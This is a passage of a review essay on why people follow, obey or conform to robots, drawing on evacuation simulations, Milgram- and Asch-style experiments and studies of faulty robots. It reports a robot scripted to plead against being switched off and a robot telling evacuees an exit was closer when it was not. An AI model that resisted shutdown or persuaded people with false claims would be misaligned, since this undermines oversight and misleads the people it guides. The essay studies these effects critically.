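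Task fit is a more specific form of apparent competence. A person may think a robot is intelligent in general and still doubt that it can find a fire exit. People may also trust a robot to find the exit without thinking it generally intelligent, for example because it has "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Such a sign is easy to add and may persuade people as well as a good record would.

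The virtual evacuation is harder to explain by task fit. The humanoid attracted more followers, although leading someone out of a building seems to require only a map and a way of moving, which a less humanlike robot can also have. Guiding frightened people could be considered a social job, but if researchers decide which jobs are social only after seeing the results, task fit can explain any outcome.

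To test the idea properly, researchers would have to measure in advance how well each robot fits each task. They could ask one group of people how well a humanoid and a camera-equipped box suit two jobs, such as recognising images and judging whether a stranger is lying. A second group would then get advice from one robot on one job. If task fit matters most, the box should influence people's judgements more on the images, and the humanoid more on the stranger. The humanoid should have more influence on both jobs if people simply defer to humanlike bodies.

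## Is following a robot trust, obedience or conformity?

People can follow a robot even when they doubt its advice. Someone who walks past a fire exit behind a robot may believe it is taking a better route, but they may also be deferring to whatever seems to be in charge, copying other people, trying not to be rude or doing what they think the researchers want. Counting how many people follow the robot doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Anyone trying to make people more careful needs to know the reason, because publishing a robot's error rate won't help someone who already thinks the robot is wrong and follows it anyway.

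People who follow a robot out of trust, obedience or politeness should react differently to changes in the situation. Those who trust its advice should follow it just as readily when nobody is watching, and stop when they learn that it is wrong. Obedience means doing what someone says because they are in charge, so an obedient person may carry on while thinking the order is pointless, but should stop if a higher authority says so. People who follow out of politeness should be less likely to do so when they can refuse in private, or when following becomes dangerous.

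Conformity means changing one's answer to match others, usually a group. It is informational when the others seem to know better, so it should increase when the right answer is unclear. It is normative when people want to avoid standing out. Normative conformity can happen even when the right answer is obvious, but it should mostly disappear when people answer privately. People may also follow a robot because of demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest what participants are expected to do. In that case, they should stop following it if they come to think the researchers want something else.

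### Robots in charge of an experiment

Obedience is easiest to see in a task that nobody would choose to do. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to supply data for a machine-learning system. The experimenter was either an actor in a lab coat or a 58-centimetre-tall Nao robot with a childlike voice, controlled by a hidden operator. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time. If they tried to leave, the experimenter used up to four prompts, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

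With the human experimenter, 86% of participants kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and many then went back to the task. Some said afterwards that the robot might have been broken. Trust in its judgement doesn't explain their behaviour well, because someone who thinks a robot is malfunctioning has little reason to believe that it needs more data.

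It is less clear whom they were obeying. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers told participants they were helping the engineering department test a new robot, so someone who kept renaming files may have been doing it for the engineers. The researchers noted that people may transfer the robot's authority to a person.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared several machines on the same task. 38% of people worked to the end with a disc-shaped robot and 50% with a computer server with lights, so the Nao's humanlike body gave it no obvious advantage. People were probably responding to the server's role as experimenter, since few would rename files for over an hour out of kindness to a server. Whether people thought the robot was autonomous or remote-controlled also made no detectable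 difference. If they obeyed it only as a stand-in for a person, they should have obeyed more when they thought a person was controlling it. But the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed such an effect.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* and found that 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Participants can avoid an argument by staying at the desk and doing less, so the share who stayed to the end may overstate how fully people complied.

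Participants did not slacken in this way in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, the experiment in which coaches urged people to keep practising with radar images. They were as accurate with the robot coaches as with the human one. However, they expected a test afterwards, which gave them their own reason to practise properly.

Haring and colleagues also gave participants a personality questionnaire, which offers a rough way to separate politeness from a sense of duty. People who scored high on agreeableness, which includes a wish to get along with others, did not practise longest, which counts against politeness as the reason people kept practising. In the first study, conscientious people practised longer for the robots, which suggests that duty mattered more, but this link did not reappear among the air force cadets in the second study. Politeness may still have played a part, because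 the first study had only 40 people with robot coaches, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.3.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

Renaming files harms nobody, whereas participants in Milgram's experiments in the 1960s believed that they were giving another person electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a milder version in which either a professor or a robot gave the orders. Participants pressed a series of ten buttons for supposedly stronger and stronger shocks, up to 150 volts, the most that researchers may now use in such studies. An actor pretended to receive the shocks.

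Eighteen of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland. With the professor, one person refused at the seventh button and one at the ninth. With the robot, both refusals came at the eighth.

This does not show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in obedience runs from about 21 percentage points in the professor's favour to 21 in the robot's. Nearly everyone in both groups obeyed, so the experiment had little room to show an advantage for either. A difference might appear at higher voltages, where people have more reason to refuse.

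Participants may also have assumed that a university would not let a robot hurt anyone. If so, pressing the buttons does involve trust, but in the university rather than the robot. Similarly, people may follow a guide robot in a public building because they trust whoever put it there.

### A robot that asks not to be switched off

The robots in these experiments spoke on the researchers' behalf. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the robot contradicted the experimenter instead. The 106 students were told to do a short task with a Nao robot and then switch it off. In one version, the student and the robot guided each other across a board of landscape pictures. In another, only the student gave directions, and in a third, the student described a route to the robot. As the student was about to switch it off, the robot said, "Please,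 don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

Seventy-one students switched the robot off and 35 (33%) did not. But the 35 include students who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition and secretly controlling the robot, assured them that switching it off would do no harm, and everyone eventually did. Some of these students were asking the human to decide, so the 33% is not the share who put the robot's wishes above the human's.

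The robot gave no advice, so the students are unlikely to have hesitated because they believed it was right. Students who felt more tension after its plea, or were less comfortable with it, were more likely to leave it on. Őrsi and colleagues say their experiment cannot show whether these students were too startled to act or were complying with a robot that seemed frightened. The experiment also had no group with a silent robot, so some students may have hesitated for reasons other than its plea.

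The robot's rank made little difference to whether students left it on. They did so 34% of the time when it was an equal partner and 29% when they supervised it, a gap that could easily be chance. Compared with equal partners, supervisors who switched it off did so faster, and supervisors who left it on took longer to decide.

The experimenter's instruction may not have made much difference either. Őrsi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, in which the experimenter only mentioned that people could switch the robot off if they liked. About a third of those who heard that robot object left it on, nearly the same share as when the experimenter had given a direct order. In a third experiment, by Bartneck and colleagues, everyone switched the robot off, but they hesitated almost three times as long if it had behaved intelligently and agreeably. A plea can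 evidently delay people, but none of these experiments shows that it would make them ignore a human's instruction when doing so was dangerous.

### Groups of robots

Researchers have studied conformity to robots by adapting an experiment that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Several actors say which of three lines is as long as a fourth, and then a participant answers the same question. In some rounds, the actors all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants repeated it in about a third of those rounds, although people answering alone are right about 99% of the time.

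Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, replaced the actors with four Nao robots. Adults who judged line lengths and chose the past tense of verbs conformed to human actors but not to the robots. Shiomi and Hagita also found no conformity among adults, whether or not the robots coordinated their movements.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues tested both adults and children. Sixty adults judged the lines alone, with three human actors or with three Nao robots. The actors and the robots gave wrong answers in 12 of 18 rounds. The actors clearly made people less accurate in those rounds, but the robots did not. Measured in log-odds, the largest drop in accuracy within the robots' 95% confidence interval is less than a third of the drop with the actors.

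Children aged seven to nine behaved differently. When the robots were wrong, the 22 children who sat with them made more mistakes than the 21 who worked alone. Of their mistakes, 74% matched the robots' answer, compared with about half expected if the two wrong lines in each round were equally tempting. The children did no worse than usual when the robots were right, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

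Vollmer and colleagues interpret the children's behaviour as normative conformity because the lines were easy to judge. But the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought the robots could see, and a child might suppose that a robot's eyes are better than their own. The children were also told that they were taking an "eye test", while the adults read that the research was about visual discrimination in humans and robots, which suggested that the robots might make mistakes. The researchers did not test children with a group of other children, so it is unclear whether robots influence a child more or less than peers would.

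An adult experimenter had introduced the robots, so the children may have been deferring to the adult. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be a form of peer pressure, because most robots will have owners, who can influence people through them.

### When adults do conform

*Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) reports that adults changed their answers to match robots 15 centimetres tall and shaped like snowmen. Each participant played a game with three of the robots, choosing which of six whimsical pictures best fitted a word such as "irony". All 30 participants could then change their answer, but only half were first shown how many players had picked each picture. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked the same picture, which was a reasonable choice but different from the participant's.

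In these rounds, participants who saw the robots' choices switched to them 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not see them. In the round with the word "control", every participant picked a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. In the other five rounds, people who saw the robots' choices switched about 35% of the time.

People therefore conformed when they were unsure, as informational conformity predicts. In written answers afterwards, 69% of those who had seen the robots' choices said they had changed their minds because the robots seemed smarter or because a majority is usually right. After switching, people switched again in the next such round 55% of the time if the robots had been right and 29% of the time if they had been wrong, as one would also expect if people were using the robots' choices as evidence.

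| Experiment | Participants | Task | Did they conform to the robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandstetter and colleagues | adults | line lengths and verb forms | no |
| Vollmer and colleagues | adults | easy line lengths | no |
| Vollmer and colleagues | children aged 7–9 | easy line lengths | yes |
| Salomons and colleagues | adults | matching pictures to words | yes |

To follow robots, adults probably need both doubt about their own answer and some reason to think the robots know better, though nobody has varied the two separately. In Brandstetter and colleagues' study, adults did not follow the robots even on lines that were hard to judge. Not knowing which line is longer does not give a person a reason to think that a robot knows. In the picture game, the robots had already agreed with most people on the easy words, and participants learned the right answer after each round, so they could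 see how well the robots were doing.

If so, adults who conform to robots are mostly trusting them. The rule in the first section would describe their decision, since they are comparing the chance that the robots are wrong with the chance that they themselves are. People who don't know where a building's exits are would be in a similar position even with only one robot. Someone who can see an exit is closer to Asch's participants, and an adult in that position should be able to resist a robot. Most of the students in the virtual evacuation at Merced did not resist, so conformity explains their behavior only partly, at best.

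### Guessing what the experimenter wants

According to The Christian Science Monitor, the Georgia Tech researchers suggested that their volunteers might have followed the robot because they knew they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. If any of these explanations is right, the volunteers' behavior in the smoke is weak evidence of what people would do in a real fire.

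One way to answer this objection is to ask participants for their reasons. The Georgia Tech researchers asked volunteers whether their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it. However, Weerawardhana and colleagues point out that this question may prompt people to give trust as their reason and leave out other reasons. Saying that one trusted a robot is also less embarrassing than saying that one was playing along.

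In the picture game, participants' answers about peer pressure depended on how they were asked. None of the participants who saw the robots' choices gave peer pressure as a reason for changing their answers. But on a rating scale, they reported feeling more pressure from the robots than the other group did, and those who felt more pressure switched more often.

Researchers can also exclude participants who worked out what the experiment was testing. Haring and colleagues excluded five of their 74 civilian volunteers because those five knew Milgram's research. This removes only the people who admit to recognising the procedure, and participants can guess what a researcher wants without having heard of Milgram.

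The free-roaming practice in the Merced procedure shows participants that they can leave the robot, but they may still follow it out of obedience because they feel expected to. The people renaming files also had permission to leave, and many mentioned it while arguing with the robot, but they kept working.

All the Merced students whose robot switched itself off escaped or hid, which suggests that participants cared about avoiding the danger. But the shutdown also removed the main clue about what the researchers wanted. The result therefore doesn't show whether students followed a working robot because they trusted it or because they thought that was the task, since either group would have escaped without it.

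To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could describe the procedure to people who have not taken part and ask what they think the experimenter hopes to see. If most say the experimenter hopes participants will follow the robot, demand characteristics would be a serious alternative to trust as an explanation. If most say the experimenter hopes participants will notice the robot's mistakes and escape, the students who followed it were doing the opposite of what the experiment seemed to call for.

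Demand characteristics can also make people follow robots less. One player in the picture game reported switching away from the robots' answer once or twice because of "feeling manipulated". Faber and colleagues avoided much of the problem by having their robot approach students who thought the experiment had ended, but researchers could hardly stage a fire for people who think an experiment is over.

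People guess what others want outside laboratories too. A visitor who meets a guide robot in a hospital will assume that the hospital wants people to follow it, and will usually be right. But a mock fire cannot reproduce the danger of complying when the robot is heading the wrong way.

### Complying without trust

Weerawardhana and colleagues tried to find out how often people would give trust as a reason for complying with a robot if nobody suggested it. In three studies, they presented a robot that announced a fire and asked people to follow it, one that asked for identification, and one that asked people to unplug another robot's internet cable. They then asked people why they would comply, or which assurances would persuade them to.

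Many people supplied their own reasons to believe the robot. Some invented a purpose for it, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be there. Others compared it with robots they knew from films or home. One was ready to listen to it because it was like the intelligent little robots in *Star Wars*. The researchers suspect that some participants made up these stories to justify a decision they had already made.

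Who had sent the robot mattered more when people were reluctant to comply. In one study, 50 people read the three scenarios online and said whether they would comply, first without knowing who had sent the robot and then after learning that a specialist, such as a security guard or fire marshal, had sent it.

| Request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had sent the robot |
|---|---|---|
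| Follow the robot in a fire | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 32% | 44% |

These gains fit the idea that people defer to a human authority through the robot. But the same people answered both questions, and the second question made it fairly obvious what might change their minds. Mentioning the specialist also made some people more suspicious, including one who said "the robot could be lying".

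Weerawardhana and colleagues think the Georgia Tech volunteers, like some of their own participants, may have felt they had no choice but to follow the robot. This explanation fits the Georgia Tech experiment less well than their own, because their participants imagined a fire without being told about any exits, whereas the Georgia Tech volunteers could have gone back the way they came. It fits the Merced students least well, because they passed a safe exit or hiding place.

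Choosing a risky option is also different from feeling that one has no choice. One participant would rather take a chance on the robot belonging to the organisation than risk being caught in a fire. This person compared two risks and decided to rely on the robot, which is trust by most definitions, even if the robot's behaviour had done little to justify it.

The researchers think the request for identification is the best of their three tests of trust, because it involves both a risk and a real choice. But the conditions that Wagner and colleagues set out also include a reward for trusting the robot, and people gain almost nothing by putting their driving licence on its back. They might agree to do it out of obedience or politeness, or refuse because they see no point in it. A guide robot that offers a possibly faster way out, while a slower but safe exit stays in view, would be a better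 test because people could gain by following it and would still have another way out.

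## Does seeing a robot fail stop people following it?

In the smoky corridor at Georgia Tech, all 13 volunteers who had seen the robot go into the wrong room followed it a few minutes later. But in the same researchers' computer simulation of an evacuation, only about a quarter of people followed a robot that had taken a similar detour. These results are hard to reconcile if people simply keep track of a robot's mistakes.

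Seeing a robot make an error seems to discourage people from following it mainly when they can easily see another way to reach their goal. What the robot tells them afterwards also matters. In one simulation, a one-line promise at the right moment made people as willing to follow a robot that had guided them badly as one that had guided them well.

### Bad guides on a screen

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes the maze experiments mentioned in the first section, where people played either for a cash bonus or for their character's life. According to an earlier report by Robinette and colleagues, a good guide reached the exit in about 30 seconds, a slow one took about 90 seconds, and a failed one drove to a corner and stopped.

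In the bonus version, 85% of the 106 participants took the robot into the first maze. In the emergency version, 70% of the 129 participants did, and many people explained that they were unwilling to trust a machine with their survival. Participants then decided whether to take the robot into a second maze.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot lead online participants to a meeting room in a virtual office building, either directly or after looping through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

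| Simulation | Used the robot after good guidance | Used the robot after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, cash bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Maze, emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Office fire | 40 of 56 (71%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |

The maze figures include only people who chose the robot the first time, which may be why they are higher than the office figures.

The kind of failure made little difference. People were about as likely to go back to the slow guide as to the one that stopped in a corner. But they had to recognise the failure first, and in pilot tests some people followed an endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes before they realised anything was wrong.

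In the bonus version, the drop from 83% to 70% could easily be due to chance. Going back to a bad guide could also be reasonable. The researchers had told participants that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and $0.50 on their own, so using the robot again made sense for anyone who thought it would probably guide them well next time. The odds were similar in the emergency version, where participants had read that about half of people survived without a robot. The robot always performed as it had before, but participants could not know that it would.

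Many people also said they used a bad robot guide again out of curiosity, which would not apply in a real fire. In the bonus version, 15 of the 42 people who used a bad guide again gave this reason, as did 13 of about 30 in the emergency version.

### Why the corridor was different

The corridor experiment was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the conflict. If half of people would follow a robot after a bad start, as in the emergency maze, the probability that 13 in a row would do so would be about one in 8,000. At the office simulation's rate of 24%, it would be about one in 100 million. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) also reports a high rate of following in a larger study of 112 people, with about 95% of participants following a robot's guidance.

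The robot's physical presence in the corridor may have made people more likely to follow it, but people can also follow an error-prone virtual robot. In the virtual evacuation at Merced, 59% of students followed a robot that had gone the wrong way twice and admitted it. Time pressure is not a good explanation, because the online participants had a countdown on their screens and the volunteers in the corridor had no deadline. Real smoke may have made the danger more vivid, though the volunteers did not find the emergency very realistic.

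Whether people follow a robot may depend more on the other exits available than on whether they have seen it fail. Of the 149 people in the online office simulation who did not follow the robot, 126 went to the nearby marked exit, whose sign was in plain view close to the robot. Only 11 went back to the main entrance. In the corridor experiment, the alternative was the doorway the volunteers had come in by, and few of them noticed its exit signs. Someone who misses the signs has to remember the way back, and very few people in the simulation left that way.

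The instructions also differed. Participants in the simulation were told that they could take any path and that their pay did not depend on their choice. The volunteers in the corridor had no such reassurance, and they had just followed the robot at the researchers' request. Someone at home can also ignore a robot on a screen without anyone seeing.

Researchers could easily test these explanations by removing the sign from the simulation for some participants and the reassurance for others. If most people then followed the bad guide, the corridor result would have depended more on how the simulation presented the choice than on how people judge robots.

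### A faulty robot at home

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found a similar gap between what people thought of a robot and what they did, without staging an emergency. They introduced 40 people to a home companion robot. For some it worked properly, and for others it made errors in its movements and spoken responses. The robot then made several unusual requests.

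People who met a faulty robot rated it less reliable and trustworthy than people who met a working one did, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Salem and Dautenhahn (2015) note that following some of the requests would have damaged property or breached privacy. For example, the robot asked people to pour orange juice on a plant, and 27 of the 40 did. Nobody said they complied because of the robot's authority.

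What the robot asked for mattered more than how well it had been working. Morales, Carter and colleagues report in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* that people were more likely to follow an instruction if they could easily undo any damage. Under the rule in the first section, both the possible harm and the robot's record should count, but these participants seem to have considered only the harm.

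They may have had a good reason to disregard the robot's record, since a robot that steers badly could still pass on its owner's wishes correctly. In the mazes, by contrast, the robot had failed at the same job it was offering to do again.

The sample was also small. If there were 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 25-percentage-point difference in how many poured the juice. The result rules out the idea that a few visible faults make nearly everyone refuse, but they may still make some people more careful.

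More frightening errors may have a greater effect. Morales and colleagues had 64 people watch Baxter, the tall robot from the air force study, pack groceries. Baxter damaged some of the groceries by crushing a bag of crisps or pushing them off the table. It also either threw a foam potato past the person's shoulder or swung a cereal box close to them. At another point it failed to grip a box, and the researchers recorded whether the person helped.

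About 81% of people helped when this failure came before the others, compared with 60% when it came after them. With 32 people in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eighteen. Helping is not the same as following advice, but it required reaching into the space where the robot's arms moved, and most people were willing to do so even after seeing the robot throw or swing things near them.

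### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Designers often give robots gestures and eye contact so that people feel they are with a social partner. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested whether this helps a robot keep its influence when it makes mistakes, and concluded that it can make the robot lose more influence.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening, while for the other half it did none of this and stayed still.

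Participants chatted with Pepper and then did two tasks with it. In one, they picked the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for an item they had not chosen. In the other, they ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's critique. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

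Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that Pepper's influence score, which measures how often people changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10 when the robot made errors. Trust ratings also fell. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report that errors reduced both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive.

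This experiment and the one by Salem and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results look opposite. The home robot's faults were separate from its requests, whereas Pepper's faults included the arguments it used to persuade people. Someone who ignores an illogical argument may be judging the argument rather than distrusting the robot for its earlier mistakes. A fairer comparison would have Pepper make mistakes in one round and argue well in the next.

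The evidence that the expressive robot loses more trust or influence after errors is less direct. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further for the expressive version. In their own article, Ayaz and colleagues make the narrower claim that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. According to Drexel University, trust fell for both versions, but lower trust went along with less influence over people's choices only for the expressive one.

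The team used a forehead sensor to record activity at the front of the brain. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in regions people use to notice broken norms and work out what others intend. The motionless robot's errors did not produce this pattern. The researchers think people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as bad behaviour and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

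Topoglu and colleagues also measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, in participants' saliva. It rose during the errors. With the expressive robot, participants with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers therefore suggest that oxytocin makes people more alert to social misbehaviour and does not always promote bonding.

These links are uncertain because they come partly from exploratory analyses with about 25 people in each group. Suppose trust and influence had a correlation of 0.5 for the expressive robot and 0.1 for the motionless one. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the true correlations were the same. In addition, all the participants were young men, and the stakes were low.

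By contrast, Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) reports that in an earlier study of another humanoid assistant, BERT2, expressiveness was likely to increase trust even if the robot made mistakes. The type of error may explain the difference. Pepper interrupted people and talked nonsense, which is particularly rude from a partner who has been nodding along. A wrong turn in a corridor is not rude, so an expressive guide robot might not lose as much trust for making one.

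It isn't obvious that designers should avoid that penalty, because people are safer if they notice that a robot has become unreliable and stop following it. The motionless Pepper may be the more worrying of the two, because people's trust in it did not predict whether they took its advice. Expressive behaviour would be a safety problem if it made people more likely to follow a faulty robot, or to reject a still reliable one after a single harmless mistake. The Pepper experiment tested neither possibility.

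### Apologies and promises

In the office simulation, Robinette and colleagues also tried to win people back after the robot's detour. The robot displayed a message in a speech bubble, either on reaching the meeting room or during the emergency, as people were choosing an exit. The early promise was to be a better guide "next time", and the late one was to be a better guide "this time". The reported totals and test results imply these counts:

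| Message after the detour | When it appeared | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Empty speech bubble | during the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Apology | on reaching the room | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Promise | on reaching the room | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Apology | during the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Promise | during the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| "This exit is closer" | during the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

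After a late message, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had made no mistake (71%). For apologies alone, the difference between early and late messages could be due to chance. But if apologies and promises are combined, 41% of people followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in a thousand.

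Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is less convincing because there may never be a next time, whereas a late promise is about a decision the person is already facing. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers counted only people who could still identify the message at the end.

However, that rule could make late messages look more effective than they were. People who headed straight for the exit sign had little time to read a late message, so they were more likely to fail the memory check and be excluded from the results, while people who followed the robot had the message in front of them. The empty bubble result is somewhat reassuring, because that group also seems to have lost people to the check, and only 39% of those who remained followed the robot.

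Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment and found an even larger gap: 23% followed the robot after an early message, compared with 70% after a late one. But they dropped 234 of their 558 participants for failing the memory check. Only 33 of the roughly 60 people recruited for the late-message group remained. In the extreme case, if everyone dropped from that group had ignored the robot, the true rate would be about 38%. The late message probably has a real effect, but these experiments do not show how large it is.

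Nayyar and Wagner then varied the procedure to find out why timing matters. When the late message disappeared after three seconds, 53% followed the robot, down from 70%. The researchers took the drop as a sign that people need time to absorb the message, but it could easily be chance. Shortening the survey between the detour and the alarm made no clear difference either.

Removing the emergency had a clearer effect. When the researchers just asked people to leave the building, 42% followed the robot after an early message and 50% after a late one. People could follow the robot, follow the exit sign or go back the way they came, so choosing at random would have sent only about a third of them after the robot. Nayyar and Wagner nevertheless describe these choices as close to random. A better reading is that a late promise matters most to people looking for a reason to choose quickly.

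Apologies have had mixed results elsewhere. Kohn and colleagues found that apologies repaired trust after a robot behaved unsafely, and worked better than denials. Lee and colleagues found that a robot's apology for fetching the wrong item made no difference to trust. The severity of the mistake may also matter. Morales and colleagues describe an experiment by Correia and colleagues in which a robot's justification for a failure improved its trustworthiness ratings only when the failure was not very severe.

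### More than one mistake

A robot that keeps making mistakes gives people better evidence that it is unreliable than one that fails once, but most research on repeated or later errors has measured trust rather than compliance. The results also depend on when researchers measure trust. In one study by Desai and colleagues, cited by Morales and colleagues, an error at the end of a session lowered final trust ratings more than an error at the beginning, perhaps because those ratings mostly reflected what people had just seen. In a second study by Desai and colleagues, also cited there, which tracked trust throughout the session, unreliable behaviour lowered trust more overall when it came early.

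In an experiment, Lucas and colleagues measured how a robot's conversational errors affected its influence. A robot that made errors early in the session could recover its influence, particularly if it later chatted sociably with the person. Errors late in the session reduced its influence more, especially if the robot had already built a good rapport.

First impressions can also last for days. *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026) had people work with a robot on four consecutive days and switched them between a reliable version and one that made errors. People who started with the faulty version reported more rapport when they moved to the reliable one. Building staff who have put up with a bad guide robot for months may welcome its replacement more warmly than its performance justifies.

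### Persuading people to follow a robot that is still faulty

A robot can also try to persuade people by giving a reason. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, the robot's explanations helped draw people away from the crowd. But the project's researchers warned in their 2020 poster, *Interactive and Collaborative Robot assisted Emergency Evacuations*, that explanations may cause overtrust.

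The office simulation shows how this could happen. The message "This exit is closer" was not really true, because the marked exit was about as close. Participants did not try to check it, and 73% followed the robot. The promise to be a better guide was no more informative, since the researchers had written it in advance and nothing about the robot had changed.

Suppose 200 robots have each made a mistake and engineers then repair half of them. Each robot guides one person and promises at the last moment to do better. If the promise raises following from 24% to 79% in both groups, as it did in the simulation, about 55 more people will follow the repaired robots and about 55 more will follow the faulty ones. In signal detection terms, the promise lowers people's criterion for following a robot without improving their ability to tell repaired robots from faulty ones (d′).

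Robinette and colleagues advise that a robot should wait to address its mistake until people next have to decide whether to trust it. This may be the best way to keep people following, but it leaves them only seconds to check what the robot says. It would be safer for the robot to report the mistake immediately, while people still have time to look for another exit, and to promise better guidance only if it has found and fixed the cause.

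## What uncertainty and time pressure do to acceptance

When a robot promises at the last moment to do better, the people it is guiding are unsure which way to go, have only seconds to decide and may be frightened. Uncertainty, time pressure and fear occur together in emergencies, but each could lead people to accept advice for a different reason. Someone who doesn't know where the exits are may follow a robot after thinking calmly about it. Someone in a hurry may follow because working out another route takes too long, and someone who is afraid may follow because they don't notice the exit sign.

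An experiment that stages a whole emergency cannot show whether uncertainty, haste or fear made people follow the robot. Suppose 80% of people follow a robot during a mock fire and 40% follow it on an ordinary day. The 40-point difference could come from any one of the three conditions or from a combination, since haste might matter only when people are already unsure. Three conditions that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, and this experiment tests only the two in which all are present or all are absent. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's group, acknowledges part of this problem by listing the reason for the emergency among the factors whose effect on evacuees is still speculative.

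### When people are unsure of their own answer

Students in the drone task deferred to the robot more often when they were less confident at the start. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found the same pattern with a face-recognition program. They asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, then showed them the program's answer and let them change their own. The researchers had told everyone, truthfully, that the program would be right 92.3% of the time.

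When the program was right, people switched to its answer on 30% of the trials where they had been guessing and 6.7% of those where they had felt sure. These figures include trials where the program already agreed with them. The reported counts imply that when the program disagreed with them, people switched roughly 70% of the time if they had been guessing and about a quarter of the time if they had felt sure.

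Relying more on advice when unsure is sensible, but these participants should have relied on it more even when they felt sure. If a question has two possible answers and an adviser disagrees with a person, exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be how often the adviser is right on such questions and *p* how often the person is. If their errors are unrelated,

chance the adviser is right = *a*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

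Participants who felt sure were right 74% of the time. With the program's accuracy *a* at 0.923 and theirs *p* at 0.74, the program would be right in about 81% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Participants undertrusted the program, and feeling sure made this worse. They finished with 79% of their answers correct, but could have reached 92% by copying the program every time.

The formula gives more than 50% whenever *a* is larger than *p*, so uncertainty is a good reason to follow an adviser only if the adviser is more likely to be right about the same question. If a question is so hard that the person and the adviser are each right 60% of the time, the formula gives exactly 50% and switching to the adviser's answer gains nothing. In a fire, the smoke that hides an exit from a person may also hide it from the robot's camera.

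People sometimes allow for an automated aid being less reliable on harder problems. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found that people in a simulated ship collision-avoidance task complied less with an aid on harder problems, where it was less reliable. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people sorting shapes sought more automated help on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, which could make them perform worse when the help was unreliable.

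People may also follow a robot's advice to take an uncertain option when they already have a sure one. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which a person and a humanoid robot picked bricks of different values. On the first move, the person could see a brick of the highest value in the game, but the robot pointed to one hidden from their view. People chose the hidden brick about 30% of the time, even though it could not be worth more and might have been worth less. It turned out to be worth the same, so they lost nothing. The researchers think people trusted the robot too much, though they also suggest some were trying to be kind to it.

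### A long run of good results

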